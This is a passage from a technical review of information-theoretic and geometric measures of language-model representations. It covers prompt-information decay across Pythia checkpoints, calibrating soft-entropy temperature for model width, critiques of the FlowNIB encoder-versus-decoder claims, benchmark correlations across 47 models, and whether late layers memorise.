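| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 4,000 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 143,000 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Beyond the first layer, the trained model lost information about the prompt faster than the untrained one. Most of this change came between steps 128 and 512 (roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens), within the first 0.4 per cent of training. The first layer did not change until after step 1,000. Averaging over layers would have obscured this difference in timing, and a series of checkpoints starting at step 1,000 would have missed the earlier change. The last layers of Pythia-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B also had higher exponents after training (0.58 in both) than before (0.33 and 0.18).

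Part of the decay is dilution. If attention is uniform, a prompt of 28 tokens receives 64 per cent of the attention 16 tokens later, but only 3 per cent after 1,000 tokens. Information can also reach a position indirectly, through later tokens that already carry some of it, which Xiang calls relay. In layer 11 of the untrained network, relay accounted for 97 per cent of the squared difference at the longest distances and hardly decayed. By step 512 it had begun to decay, which made the whole difference fade faster.

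To test the role of dilution, Xiang increased attention to the prompt just enough to offset its shrinking share. This lowered α in layer 11 from 0.35 to 0.06 at step 0 and from 0.65 to 0.25 at the end of training. The change also raised the trained model's perplexity by 16 per cent, so the altered model behaved somewhat differently from the original. But an equally strong boost to other tokens lowered the trained model's α much less, from 0.65 to 0.53.

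Xiang also shuffled the sentences of the continuations. This changed no exponent by more than 0.01 in untrained Pythia-160m. In the deep layers of the trained models, shuffling made the prompt fade more slowly, lowering the exponents by 0.02 to 0.11 in Pythia-160m and by 0.09 to 0.18 in Pythia-1B. The fading therefore depends partly on whether the later text is coherent, which is a reason to use the same texts at every checkpoint.

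The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the network, the difference eventually shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. For trained models, the bound is too loose to predict anything at the lengths Xiang tested, so the exponents for these models come only from measurement.

In untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a linear probe could still detect a one-character change in the prompt 512 tokens later, but in the trained model it could not. The difference that such a change makes to the vectors shrinks without reaching zero, so the whole preceding text can still be identified from them, but a simple predictor may no longer detect the change.

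### Linguistic labels across checkpoints

Li and Subramani's probes for a word's dictionary form became less accurate during pretraining, yet their selectivity rose in OLMo-2-7B, so accuracy on the random control labels must have fallen even more. Predicting either set of labels requires the probe to recognise individual words, so the most likely explanation is that word identity became harder for a probe to read. This agrees with the late loss of current-token information in the same model.

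*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looks for features without choosing labels in advance. A crosscoder is a network that learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints, so researchers can see which features appear, persist or vanish. At 1 billion tokens, the features that most influenced Pythia-1B's grammatical judgements included detectors for specific tokens, such as the ending "-ans", and for irregular forms. By 4 billion tokens, there were features for broader categories, such as nouns for groups of people. This evidence comes from descriptions of the five highest- and five lowest-ranked features at each checkpoint, so it illustrates a shift but doesn't measure its size.

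Models also seem to learn form before meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* tests constructions such as "let alone" at 19 logarithmically spaced checkpoints of Pythia-12B. The model learned to use them grammatically before it learned what they imply, and its grasp of their meaning improved more gradually. The tests measure the model's outputs, so they show when it could use this knowledge rather than when a layer first contained it.

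Probe accuracy can also change simply because training continues. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports that probes for parts of speech improved by 1.46 to 1.76 points at the last layer after further training with added information about concepts. The probes also improved by 1.52 points in matched models trained without that information. Without this comparison, the improvement would have looked like an effect of the added information. At the first layer, accuracy hardly changed in any of the models.

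### Where the measure decides the shape

The Pythia results consistently show large changes early in pretraining. The prompt begins to fade faster at 0.3 to 1 billion tokens, the regime boundary in Pythia-1.4B falls at 0.5 to 1 billion, and broader grammatical features appear by 4 billion. However, the same token count can mark different stages of development in different model families. At about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-1B already had these grammatical features, while OLMo 2 7B was still producing repetitive text. The families differ in batch size and learning-rate schedule, and either could shift the timing.

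Results differ for the later part of training. Conklin and colleagues found Pythia 6.9B still expanding late in training, while Li and colleagues include it among the models whose effective rank rises and then falls. Both can be right because effective rank, much like H(Z), measures the overall spread of the vectors, whereas input information is H(Z) − H(Z|X). For example, if H(Z) falls from 6 to 5.5 bits while H(Z|X) falls from 5.5 to 4.5, the estimated input information doubles from 0.5 to 1 bit. The representations contract overall, but the vectors for each token contract more.

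The two studies also measure different vectors. Li and colleagues used one position per text in the last layer, subtracted the mean vector and kept differences in length. Conklin and colleagues used every position and layer, kept the mean and discarded length. If all the vectors acquire a large common component, the soft entropy falls, but the effective rank of the centred vectors can stay the same.

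Even two measures of dimension can diverge during training. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites earlier work on training in which a nonlinear measure of dimension tracked how models combine meanings, while a linear one tracked more superficial properties of the text. The paper also examines whether each measure stays the same when the hidden vectors' coordinates change but the model's function does not. A measure that does not stay the same can rise or fall during training without any change in what the model computes.

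The late part of every curve is harder to interpret because the learning rate declines during training in both Pythia and OLMo 2, so late compression coincides with smaller and smaller updates. Neither Conklin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compare these runs with ones at a constant learning rate. Continuing two copies of a run from the peak of the expansion, one at a constant rate and the other at a declining rate, would show whether compression depends on the decline. Computing soft entropy and effective rank on the same layers and positions of both copies would also distinguish a change in the model from a difference between the measures.

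## Comparing models of different architecture and size

All checkpoints of one model have the same width, depth and tokeniser, so a fixed estimator treats them alike. Two models may differ in all three, and each difference can raise or lower an estimate even if both models keep the same information.

| Difference | Effect on the estimate | Correction | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Vectors look more alike to soft entropy as width grows | Calibrate the temperature for each width | The vectors may fill only a small part of the space |
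| Depth | An average over layers mixes different stages of processing | Compare layers at the same relative depth | Equal depth need not mean an equal stage |
| Vector scale | Long vectors dominate linear-kernel entropy and spread over more bins | Scale every vector to length 1 | This discards whatever the length encodes |
| Tokeniser | X, Y and the size of each group change | Define X and Y as words or characters | One model may process a word over more positions |
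| Visible context | An encoder has direct access to the "next" token | Cut the text before the label | Encoders rarely meet cut-off text in training |
| Pooling | First, last and average vectors keep different things | Try every method on every model | Each method suits some designs better |
| Training data | The test text may resemble one model's training text more | Use several collections, including text newer than both models | Data and design still vary together |

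### Width and temperature

The cosines between a vector and soft entropy's random reference points have a standard deviation of about 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.022 at width 2,048 and 0.016 at width 4,096. If the estimator divides these cosines by the same temperature ε for both models, the scaled cosines vary less in the wider model, so each of its vectors is spread more evenly over the reference points.

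Conklin and colleagues therefore calculate ε from the width. At temperature ε, the estimator in effect blurs each vector into a patch on the sphere. In many dimensions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this patch and a uniform spread is about 1/(2dε²) nats. With m reference points, the estimator can record a divergence of at most ln m. Setting the two equal gives

ε ≈ 1/√(2d ln m).

For m = 100, ln m is 4.605. At width 2,048 the temperature is 1/√(2 × 2,048 × 4.605) = 1/137, or about 0.0073. At width 4,096 it is 1/194, or about 0.0051. In practice they use tighter bounds than this formula and compute ε once per model.

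The patch's divergence from uniform also limits how much information the blurred vectors can carry about the input. Here is that limit in bits, calculated from the unrounded temperatures.

| Width | ε = 0.0073 | ε = 0.0051 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 4,096 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

If both models use 0.0073, the wider model has only half the narrower model's range. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that larger models keep less of their input, when the difference comes only from their width. If both use 0.0051, the narrower model's limit is twice what 100 reference points can record. Most of each vector's share then goes to the nearest reference point, and finer differences disappear.

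Calibration corrects for the size of the space but not for how the vectors are distributed in it. A large component shared by all of a model's vectors still lowers its estimates, and the size of this component can differ between models of the same width. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the mean vector shows how much the component lowers the estimates.

Model width affects other estimators differently. Unrelated vectors of length 1 are about √2 apart in any high-dimensional space, so a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth needs less correction for model width. With a linear kernel, model width can limit the highest possible estimate, so the number of examples in the sample should be smaller than both models' widths. A linear probe has twice as many weights per label when the vectors are twice as wide. Projecting both models' vectors onto the same number of dimensions gives their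 probes the same number of weights per label, but may discard more information from the wider model.

### Depth

Skean and colleagues match layers across models by relative depth. BERT-base has 12 layers, Pythia-410M has 24 and Mamba 370M has 48, so their halfway points are layers 6, 12 and 24. This assumes that a deeper model spreads the same processing evenly over more layers. If every model instead used its first two layers to join pieces of words, that stage would end 17 per cent of the way through BERT-base but 4 per cent of the way through Mamba. Also plotting the curves by layer number, counted from the first layer and then from the last, shows whether a conclusion depends on how the layers are matched.

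Averaging over layers, as Conklin and colleagues do, avoids having to match layers between models, but the weight of each stage then depends on the model's depth. If the first two and last two layers behave unusually in every model, they affect the average more in a 12-layer model, where they are a third of the layers, than in a 48-layer model, where they are a twelfth.

Comparing each model's best layer favours deep models, because they have more layers to choose from. If layer scores differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best of 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average and the best of 48 about 2.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real bias is smaller. Researchers can remove it by choosing the layer on one set of texts and scoring it on another.

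### Tokenisers and visible context

Suppose one model's tokeniser treats "unbelievable" as a single token and another's splits it into "un", "believ" and "able". At the end of the word, the current token is the whole word in the first model and "able" in the second. A three-token window covers three words in the first model and one word in the second.

To compare losses between models with different tokenizers, researchers usually convert them to bits per character. If a 1,000-character text becomes 200 tokens in one model and 250 in another, average losses of 2.5 and 2 bits per token both amount to 500 bits, or 0.5 bits per character. The models predict the text equally well, although the second has a lower loss per token.

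Grouping estimators also inflate the estimates of both input and label information when the vocabulary is large, because each group contains fewer vectors. A sample of 5 million positions has an average of 156 vectors per token for a vocabulary of 32,000, but only 39 for one of 128,100. Researchers can instead group vectors by word rather than by token, measure only where both tokenisers end a word, and take the same number of vectors from each group.

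Next-token information is not comparable between an encoder, which attends to text on both sides, and a decoder, which attends only to earlier text. In "The film was not good at all, sadly", an encoder's vector at "good" can include information taken directly from the next token, "at", so its label information would be high without any prediction. Cutting the input to both models after "good" removes this shortcut, but the encoder was trained on longer passages with text on both sides.

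For a label that describes the whole text, such as sentiment, the researcher can keep the full text and pool the vectors. But in a 512-token text, an encoder computes every vector from all 512 tokens, while a decoder computes each vector only from the tokens up to that position, an average of 256.5. Averaging over positions therefore includes many decoder vectors computed from only the beginning of the text.

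### Encoders, decoders and state-space models

Skean and colleagues compared BERT, an encoder, with the decoders Pythia and Llama 3 and with Mamba, a state-space model. A state-space model carries a state h of fixed size through the text. In simplified form,

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t and y_t = C h_t + D x_t,

where x_t is a layer's input at position t and y_t its output. Attention can return to the vector at any earlier position, whereas a state-space layer has only what remains in h.

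They used seven metrics:

- **Prompt entropy** is the linear-kernel entropy of the token vectors within one prompt.
- **Dataset entropy** is the same quantity for the average vectors of many prompts.
- **Effective rank** counts the directions the vectors use.
- **Curvature** is the average angle between one step and the next, where a step is the difference between consecutive token vectors.
- **InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME** measure whether two versions of a prompt, each altered with typing errors and split words, have matching vectors.

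At any large width, curvature has a baseline of 120 degrees (a cosine of −½), which is the angle between consecutive steps when the token vectors are unrelated and equally long. Prompt entropy depends on the number of tokens, and so on the tokeniser, unless the researcher divides it by its maximum.

#### The advantage of middle layers

Skean and colleagues tested every layer's vectors on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classification, clustering and ranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. Part of the advantage comes from comparing the best of many layers with a single one, but this alone is unlikely to produce a 16-point average over many tasks.

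No layer as a whole can add information about the label, but middle layers can make that information easier to use. The last layer has to support next-token prediction, which may make properties of the whole text harder to decode from that layer.

The best metric for judging a layer's performance differed between architectures. DiME, curvature and InfoNCE had especially strong associations with task scores across layers in Pythia-410M, while LiDAR and dataset entropy had the strongest associations in BERT.

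#### What causes the dip in entropy?

Prompt entropy stayed high throughout BERT, dipped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, and followed a flatter curve in Mamba. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had a deeper dip. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each token from those before it. They found a similar dip in AIM, an image model that predicts one patch after another, but not in four image models trained in other ways.

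Autoregressive training cannot be the whole explanation, because Mamba is also trained to predict the next token. Mamba and Pythia were both trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, so comparing them with each other is more informative than comparing either with BERT.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very long first-token vectors in many decoders. These may account for part of the dip, because a linear kernel gives long vectors more weight. Skean and colleagues found that entropy fell markedly only after the residual connection added a block's output to the existing vector, as expected if the residual stream carried a very long vector. BERT normalises each vector after that addition, which limits differences in length. Repeating the comparison with all vectors scaled to length 1, and again without the first token, would test this explanation.

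Comparing versions of Llama 3 gives a closer test of the effect of attention direction. Skean and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter model with two LLM2Vec versions of it, which allow attention in both directions and were trained further for text embedding. The version trained without labelled data had higher prompt entropy than the original, while the version with an additional supervised stage had lower entropy. Attention in both directions therefore does not by itself determine whether entropy rises.

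#### Changes during training

In Pythia-410M, the middle layers changed most between step 1 and step 143,000. Their prompt entropy fell steadily and their curvature decreased, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. Li and colleagues found a rise and fall in effective rank in Pythia models. This is consistent with the steady fall in prompt entropy, because prompt entropy measures the spread of tokens within one text, while the effective rank in their study measured the spread of last-token vectors across texts. Tokens of the same text can move closer together while different texts move further apart.

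### FlowNIB: do bidirectional models keep more?

Encoders such as BERT usually classify text better than decoders of similar size. *FlowNIB* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that encoder layers retain more information about both the input and the label than decoder layers do. The paper's method estimates both quantities as follows.

1. Fine-tune a language model on a task with inputs X and labels Y.
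2. Run the texts through it once and store every layer's vectors.
3. For each layer, train critics of the MINE type, which learn to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. One estimate concerns text and vector, the other vector and label.
4. Begin with all the weight on input information and shift it gradually to label information.
5. Choose one pair of estimates from the critics' training to represent the layer.

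The training loss at step t is

L(t) = −[α(t) Î(X;Z) + (1 − α(t)) Î(Z;Y)],

where Î is an estimate and α falls from 1 to 0 by a fixed amount δ at each step. Both terms reward higher estimates. Unlike the information bottleneck objective, the loss never penalises input information.

The first version of the paper, *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (2025), also divides each estimate by the square of an effective dimension,

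d_eff = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. The input estimate uses the dimension of Z and the label estimate that of Y.

#### Models and results

The encoders were RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT, with 125 to 435 million parameters. The decoders were GPT-2, SmolLM2 and MobileLLM, with 125 to 762 million parameters. The tasks included sentiment, paraphrase, entailment, commonsense questions and numerical ratings such as the similarity of two sentences.

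Averaged over layers, the encoders had higher estimates of both input and label information, even compared with some larger decoders. The differences look modest in Kowsher and colleagues' presentation of the 2026 version. Rounded to whole numbers, average input information is 4 for the three encoders shown and for MobileLLM-600M, and 3 for the other three decoders. Label information rounds to 0 or 1 for every model.

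Encoders were also more accurate on the classification tasks. DeBERTa-v3-Base, with 184 million parameters, averaged 81.5 per cent, compared with 76.6 for MobileLLM-600M. Encoders did not have the same advantage on the numerical tasks. RoBERTa-Base and MobileLLM-125M have the same number of parameters, and their average squared errors were almost equal, at 0.206 and 0.205, although RoBERTa-Base was 8 points ahead on classification.

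Besides the direction of attention, these two models differ in depth, width, tokeniser, pretraining data and objective. RoBERTa-Base has 12 layers of width 768, and MobileLLM-125M has 30 layers of width 576.

The choice of vector also affects accuracy. Classifying from a masked position instead of a pooled vector raised DeBERTa-v3-Large's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, from 57.3 to 73.4 per cent.

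#### The two phases

Kowsher and colleagues extracted the vectors after fine-tuning had finished and then trained the estimator, so the "epochs" on the curves in the 2025 version are epochs of the estimator's training. The language model's vectors and the true information in them stay fixed throughout these epochs, but the 2025 version presents the curves as a fitting phase followed by compression.

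The schedule can create both phases. While α is near 1, training improves the input estimate. As α falls, training improves the label estimate instead, and the input estimate can get worse if the two share weights. According to the 2026 slides, each layer has two critics, but "ONE shared critic" makes the values comparable, so some sharing seems likely.

An experiment in the 2025 version supports this explanation. On a paraphrase task, varying only δ changed when compression appeared. With δ = 0.1, input information dropped early. With δ between 0.001 and 0.0001, it fell gradually while label information rose. With δ = 0.000001, the estimates barely moved. If α changes once per epoch, it falls only from 1 to 0.998 over 2,000 epochs at that setting.

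Kowsher and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that δ controls the speed of compression. Since the stored vectors are fixed, δ can only control how fast the estimator changes. Running the schedule backwards would be a simple test. If label information then rises first and input information later, the phases come from the schedule. Fixed vectors also make the schedule unnecessary, because the researcher can train a separate critic for each quantity until its estimate settles.

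The later version's abstract is clearer on this point because it calls the method "post-hoc" and makes no claim about phases during the language model's training.

#### The theorem and the normalisation

The theorem behind the comparison states that

I(X; Z→, Z←) ≥ I(X; Z→),

where Z→ is a left-to-right representation and Z← a right-to-left one. This is correct but true of any addition, including a second copy of Z→ or a list of random numbers. RoBERTa's vectors do not contain MobileLLM's vectors plus something extra. They come from different weights, so the theorem does not apply to the models in the experiment. The 2026 slides keep the same argument.

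For ordinary prompts, a decoder's vectors already identify the input, so both sides equal H(X). The tasks have roughly 2,500 to 400,000 examples, so if all the inputs are different and equally likely, H(X) is between 7.8 and 12.9 nats for every model. Differences between models' estimates must therefore reflect how easily the critics can match vectors to texts.

The 2025 version also claims that joining the two representations never lowers the effective dimension, which is false in general. If Z→ has two directions with variance 1, its effective dimension is 2. Adding two more directions, with variances 100 and 1, lowers it to 103²/10,003, or about 1.06. A slight correlation between the two parts, enough to meet the lemma's condition, would hardly change this result.

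Dividing by the squared effective dimension makes layers harder to compare. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, the effective dimension on the paraphrase task fell from 8.73 in the first layer to 1.98 in the last. If both layers had the same raw information, the last layer's estimate would be 19 times the first layer's. The encoders had higher effective dimensions than the decoders at every layer, so the division lowers their estimates more and does not explain their advantage.

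#### The case for the method

Kowsher and colleagues' best argument is that they use the same kind of estimator for every layer and model, and higher estimates go with higher accuracy. They also report that linear probes extract more from encoders at every depth, which supports the result without relying on MINE. The 2026 version limits the hypothesis to models of comparable capacity and adds an experiment on time-series forecasting, in which bidirectional attention gave lower error and more label information.

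The later version summarises each layer by the epoch with the highest value of γÎ(X;Z) + (1 − γ)Î(Z;Y), where γ = R_y/(R_x + R_y). If R_x and R_y are the ranges of the two estimates, then ranges of 4 and 1 give γ = 0.2, and one unit of label information counts as much as four units of input information. This weighting keeps the estimate with the larger range from dominating the choice. But MINE estimates are unstable, so choosing the highest value tends to select an epoch whose estimates are too high by chance. Scoring the selected critic on examples it did not train on would reduce this bias.

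The results are therefore reasonable evidence that fine-tuned encoders make information about these tasks easier to extract, but they do not establish that reading in both directions is the reason. To test this, researchers need to train the same network on the same data and change only one factor, much as Voita and colleagues did when they compared training objectives.

### Benchmark scores of 47 open models

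Conklin and colleagues tested whether information estimates predict how well a trained model performs. They averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, for 47 models from six families. They estimated input and label information on web text with one-token windows, and preference information on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used rank correlations, so a value of 1 means that the two orderings of the models are identical.

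| Estimate | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Input information ("complexity") | −0.38 |
| Label information ("expressivity") | 0.08 |
| Label information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Better models had less information about the current token, but not noticeably more about the next one. A larger share of information about the preceding few tokens was also associated with higher scores. The ratio did not predict instruction following (0.07), but preference information did (0.39).

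Preference information has the highest correlation with benchmark scores, but it may itself be close to a benchmark. Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred answers in their data are often more relevant or correct. A model that separates good answers from bad ones should therefore do well on both measures. Post-training can also raise preference information and benchmark scores together.

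#### How many independent models?

The 47 models are not independent observations, because models in one family share much of their data, their tokeniser and their training methods, and some are further-trained versions of others. This dependence can even reverse a correlation, as in this invented example.

| Family | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 30, 28, 26 |
| B | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 50, 48, 46 |

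Across all six models, the rank correlation is 0.54, about the same as the published value for the ratio, but within each family it is −1. The overall correlation is positive only because Family B has higher ratios and is also better for some other reason.

With 47 independent models, a rank correlation beyond about 0.29 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level. If only the six families counted as independent, the threshold would be 0.89, and none of the four correlations would reach it. The truth lies between these extremes. For n models in equal families of k, the effective number is roughly

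n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ_x ρ_y),

where ρ_x and ρ_y are the correlations between members of the same family on the estimate and on the score. If both are 0.7, the 47 models count as about 11 and the threshold is about 0.62. Preference information would pass and the ratio would not.

Conklin and colleagues also calculated partial correlations that hold the number of parameters constant. This addresses the concern that large models have both better scores and different representations. The partial correlations do not control for the amount of training data, release date, post-training or model family. Researchers could calculate the correlation within each family, or leave out one family at a time and check whether the result still holds.

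Vocabulary size is another possible confound, since many newer and better models have larger vocabularies. Larger vocabularies lead to smaller groups, which push the ratio towards 1 and could make it correlate positively with scores. But smaller groups also raise estimated input information, which was lower in better models, so vocabulary size is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

In a wider comparison of 75 models, Conklin and colleagues found that different families end up close together near the diagonal of the information plane. They conclude that training leads models to a similar information structure. But they did not include untrained versions of the same models, so the comparison does not show how much of the similarity comes from training and how much from the estimator.

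### Comparisons that hold up

The safest comparison is between checkpoints of one model, where only the weights change. Researchers studying several architectures can first compare checkpoints within each model, then check whether the changes have the same direction and order across models.

The next best choice is a family of models that share a tokeniser and training data, such as Pythia. The models still differ in width and depth, so soft entropy needs a calibrated temperature and their layers need to be matched. The larger models can also be less fully trained on the same amount of data, as may have happened with Pythia 6.9B.

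Researchers can compare unrelated models by subtracting each model's own untrained baseline, which shows how much training changed each one. In Xiang's measurements of how fast a prompt fades, the last layers of Pythia-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B had the same decay exponent after training, but training had raised it by 0.25 in Pythia and 0.40 in Qwen.

If the developer did not release the initial weights, researchers can draw new ones using the published architecture and initialisation scheme. Drawing several sets shows how much the untrained baseline varies. Researchers have to measure the untrained model on the same texts and positions as the trained one, with the same pooling and estimator settings.

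Subtracting the baseline removes a constant offset between models but not a difference in scale. If one model's estimator has half the range of another's, the same underlying change will measure about half as large. A baseline close to the ceiling also leaves little room for a rise. Researchers should report the baseline, the trained value and the ceiling along with the difference.

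## Do the curves show abstraction or memorisation?

Showing that a model abstracts or memorises takes evidence from outside the curves, because an estimate can fall when only the geometry of the vectors has changed. When estimated input information falls during training, researchers often conclude that the model has moved from memorising its data to abstracting from it. When estimated label information falls towards the last layers, they often conclude that those layers memorise.

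### Two definitions

A layer abstracts, relative to a label, if it gives similar vectors to inputs that differ only in ways irrelevant to that label, and different vectors to inputs whose labels differ. Suppose the numbers 1 and 2 are labelled "low" and 3 and 4 are labelled "high". A layer that abstracts gives 1 and 2 nearly the same vector, and 3 and 4 a clearly different one. A layer that gives all four numbers nearly the same vector does not abstract, because it also removes the difference between low and high. A test for abstraction therefore needs to compare how far apart the layer's vectors are for inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways and for inputs whose labels differ.

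A model memorises if it does well on examples from its training data and this success does not carry over to comparable new examples. In natural text, it is hard to know how well a model could do without memorising anything. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem with an artificial language. It has six categories of ten tokens each. Every string contains one token from each of the categories A to E, in that order, and a token from the sixth category at the start or the end. There are 2 × 10⁶ possible strings, so a model that knows the grammar, but not which strings were in its training data, needs

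log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.9 bits

for each string. If a model needs only 15 bits for a training string, the other 5.9 bits must come from memory of particular strings.

The definition also depends on which new examples count as comparable. In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) distinguish memorising individual examples from "heuristic memorization", in which a model relies on a shortcut. A classifier that labels every film review containing "good" as positive may do well on new reviews from the same website, but it fails on "not good at all". Anyone who claims that a model memorises should therefore say which held-out examples it fails on.

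### Late layers and the "generalization ridge"

The main evidence that late layers memorise comes from Chang and colleagues. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that included working out family relations from a story, answering multiple-choice commonsense questions and continuing arithmetic sequences. Their matrix-based estimate of label information typically rose through the early and middle layers, peaked before the last few, then fell. They call the peak a "generalization ridge" and attribute the fall to memorisation.

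The arithmetic task is the easiest to analyse. Each sequence has ten elements, and each element contains a signal and a random number from 0 to 99 that has no bearing on the answer. The signal at position t is

s_t = (s₀ + t·d) mod K.

With K = 13, a start of 1 and a step of 2, the first nine signals are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 0, 2 and 4, and the correct answer is 6. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on sequences with K = 13 and tested it on those and on sequences with other values of K from 5 to 25. They measured a layer's accuracy by reading a prediction directly from it.

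| Layer | Estimated label information | Accuracy, K = 13 (%) | Accuracy, other K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0185 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.1883 | 0.20 | 35.37 |
| 9 | 0.2301 | 1.47 | 40.33 |
| 10 | 0.2721 | 53.40 | 56.90 |
| 11 | 0.2475 | 79.17 | 52.67 |
| 12 | 0.0188 | 93.17 | 50.00 |

Layers 6 and 12 have almost the same estimate, although predictions from layer 6 are always wrong and those from layer 12 are nearly always right when K = 13.

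#### How much information the last layer must contain

Fano's inequality gives the least information that a given accuracy requires. If there are K possible labels and predictions from Z are wrong with probability e, then

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The 13 answers are equally likely, so H(Y) is 3.70 bits. At layer 12, e is 0.0683, and the bound is 3.70 − 0.36 − 0.24, or 3.1 bits. For layer 10 it is only 1.0 bit. The information that the accuracy guarantees therefore triples between these layers, while the estimate falls by 93 per cent.

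This calculation uses only sequences with K = 13, but the estimate probably also included other values of K. Chang and colleagues drew its samples at random from the test examples. Their overall accuracy at every layer is the mean of the other two accuracies, which suggests that the test examples were an equal mixture of sequences with K = 13 and sequences with other values. The answer then has an entropy of about 4.1 bits if those other values are equally common. Layer 12 was right 71.58 per cent of the time overall, which requires at least 1.9 bits of information about the answer. That is still about 100 times the estimate, or 70 times if the estimate is in nats.

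The kernel can produce a gap of this size without any loss of label information. Suppose 13 answers are equally common, all sequences with the same answer have the same vector, and the label embeddings are at right angles to one another. Each vector then determines the answer, so the exact information is 3.70 bits, but the estimate from Chang and colleagues' kernel still depends on how similar the vectors for different answers are.

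| Cosine between vectors for different answers | Estimated label information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.998 | 0.02 |

If the last layer adds a large common component to all its vectors, the cosines between them rise towards 1 and the estimate falls sharply. Subtracting the mean vector before scaling the vectors to length 1 would test whether this happened in GPT-2. Either way, the fall from 0.2475 to 0.0188 reflects a change in how the vectors' geometry relates to that of the label embeddings, rather than a loss of information about the label.

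#### What remains of the late-layer reading

Accuracy for other values of K fell from 56.9 per cent at layer 10 to 50.0 per cent at layer 12. If half of the 2,000 test sequences had other values of K, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The last two layers improved predictions for the training distribution but made them somewhat worse for other values of K.

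This specialisation is not necessarily memorisation. With K = 13 there are only 13 × 12 = 156 different signal sequences, and the 10,000 training examples repeat each of them about 64 times with different noise. The model would be equally accurate on new sequences with K = 13 whether it had stored all 156 or learned the rule for K = 13. If the other values of K are equally common, about 19 per cent of their answers are 13 or higher, and these numbers were never labels during fine-tuning. A last layer that had learned to favour answers from 0 to 12 would get more of these wrong without having stored any examples.

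Accuracy at the earlier layers is also hard to interpret. Layers 8 and 9 did far better on other values of K than on K = 13, where they scored below the 7.7 per cent expected from guessing among the 13 answers. It would be odd if these layers generalised well without having learned the training task, so the output matrix probably does not fit their vectors, a problem that also affects the logit lens.

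Chang and colleagues also intervened on the layers. They froze the model's weights and multiplied each block's contribution by a trainable number β:

Z_ℓ = Z_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ · block_ℓ(Z_{ℓ−1}).

Every β started at 1. Training the βs on data from a different distribution gave the last layers less weight than training them on the original distribution. Accuracy also changed after training on the different distribution.

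| Model and original task | Original distribution (%) | Different distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, arithmetic | 100.0 → 71.8 | 39.3 → 65.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, family relations | 95.8 → 97.9 | 28.7 → 32.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, commonsense | 98.1 → 80.0 | 4.2 → 14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense | 95.0 → 67.6 | 0.0 → 21.1 |

This experiment is better evidence than the information curve because it changes the layers' contributions and measures the effect. It supports the view that late layers contain adjustments specific to the training distribution. For Qwen and Llama, however, the new distribution was the family-relations task, whose answers are words such as "grandmother" instead of the letters A to E. Reducing the late layers' contribution may mainly have allowed the models to produce words again. A useful control would keep β at 1 in the last layers and train only the others. If accuracy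 on the new distribution improved just as much, the improvement would not depend specifically on the last layers.

The attention measurements are less informative. In Qwen, average attention to the correct answer option peaked at 0.23 in layer 17 and fell to 0.01 in the last layer. For GPT-2 on the arithmetic task, however, attention to the signals fell only from 0.074 to 0.056. Attention to these tokens can also be low in a late layer because earlier layers have already copied the relevant information from them.

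### Does falling input information mean abstraction?

Princeton's blog post *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the simplest form of the other reading, that compression enables generalisation and "a lossless format memorizes". De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, looked for evidence in two other phenomena, grokking and double descent.

In grokking, a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training data but does poorly on new examples for a long time, then improves on them sharply. In double descent, test error falls, rises around the point where the model can just fit its training data, and falls again as the model grows or training continues. De Mello Koch and Ghosh suggest that both have the same two phases seen in the information plane, a quick phase of fitting and a slower one in which the network discards irrelevant detail.

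Two-layer transformers were trained for a million steps on two tasks, division modulo 96 and combining two of the 120 permutations of five objects. For division, training error was almost zero by 5,000 steps, but test accuracy didn't reach its maximum until about 100,000. Input information began to fall at about the time test error began its second descent, and settled when test error reached zero. For permutations, input information and test error both began to fall at around 100,000 steps. The timing was the same in both layers.

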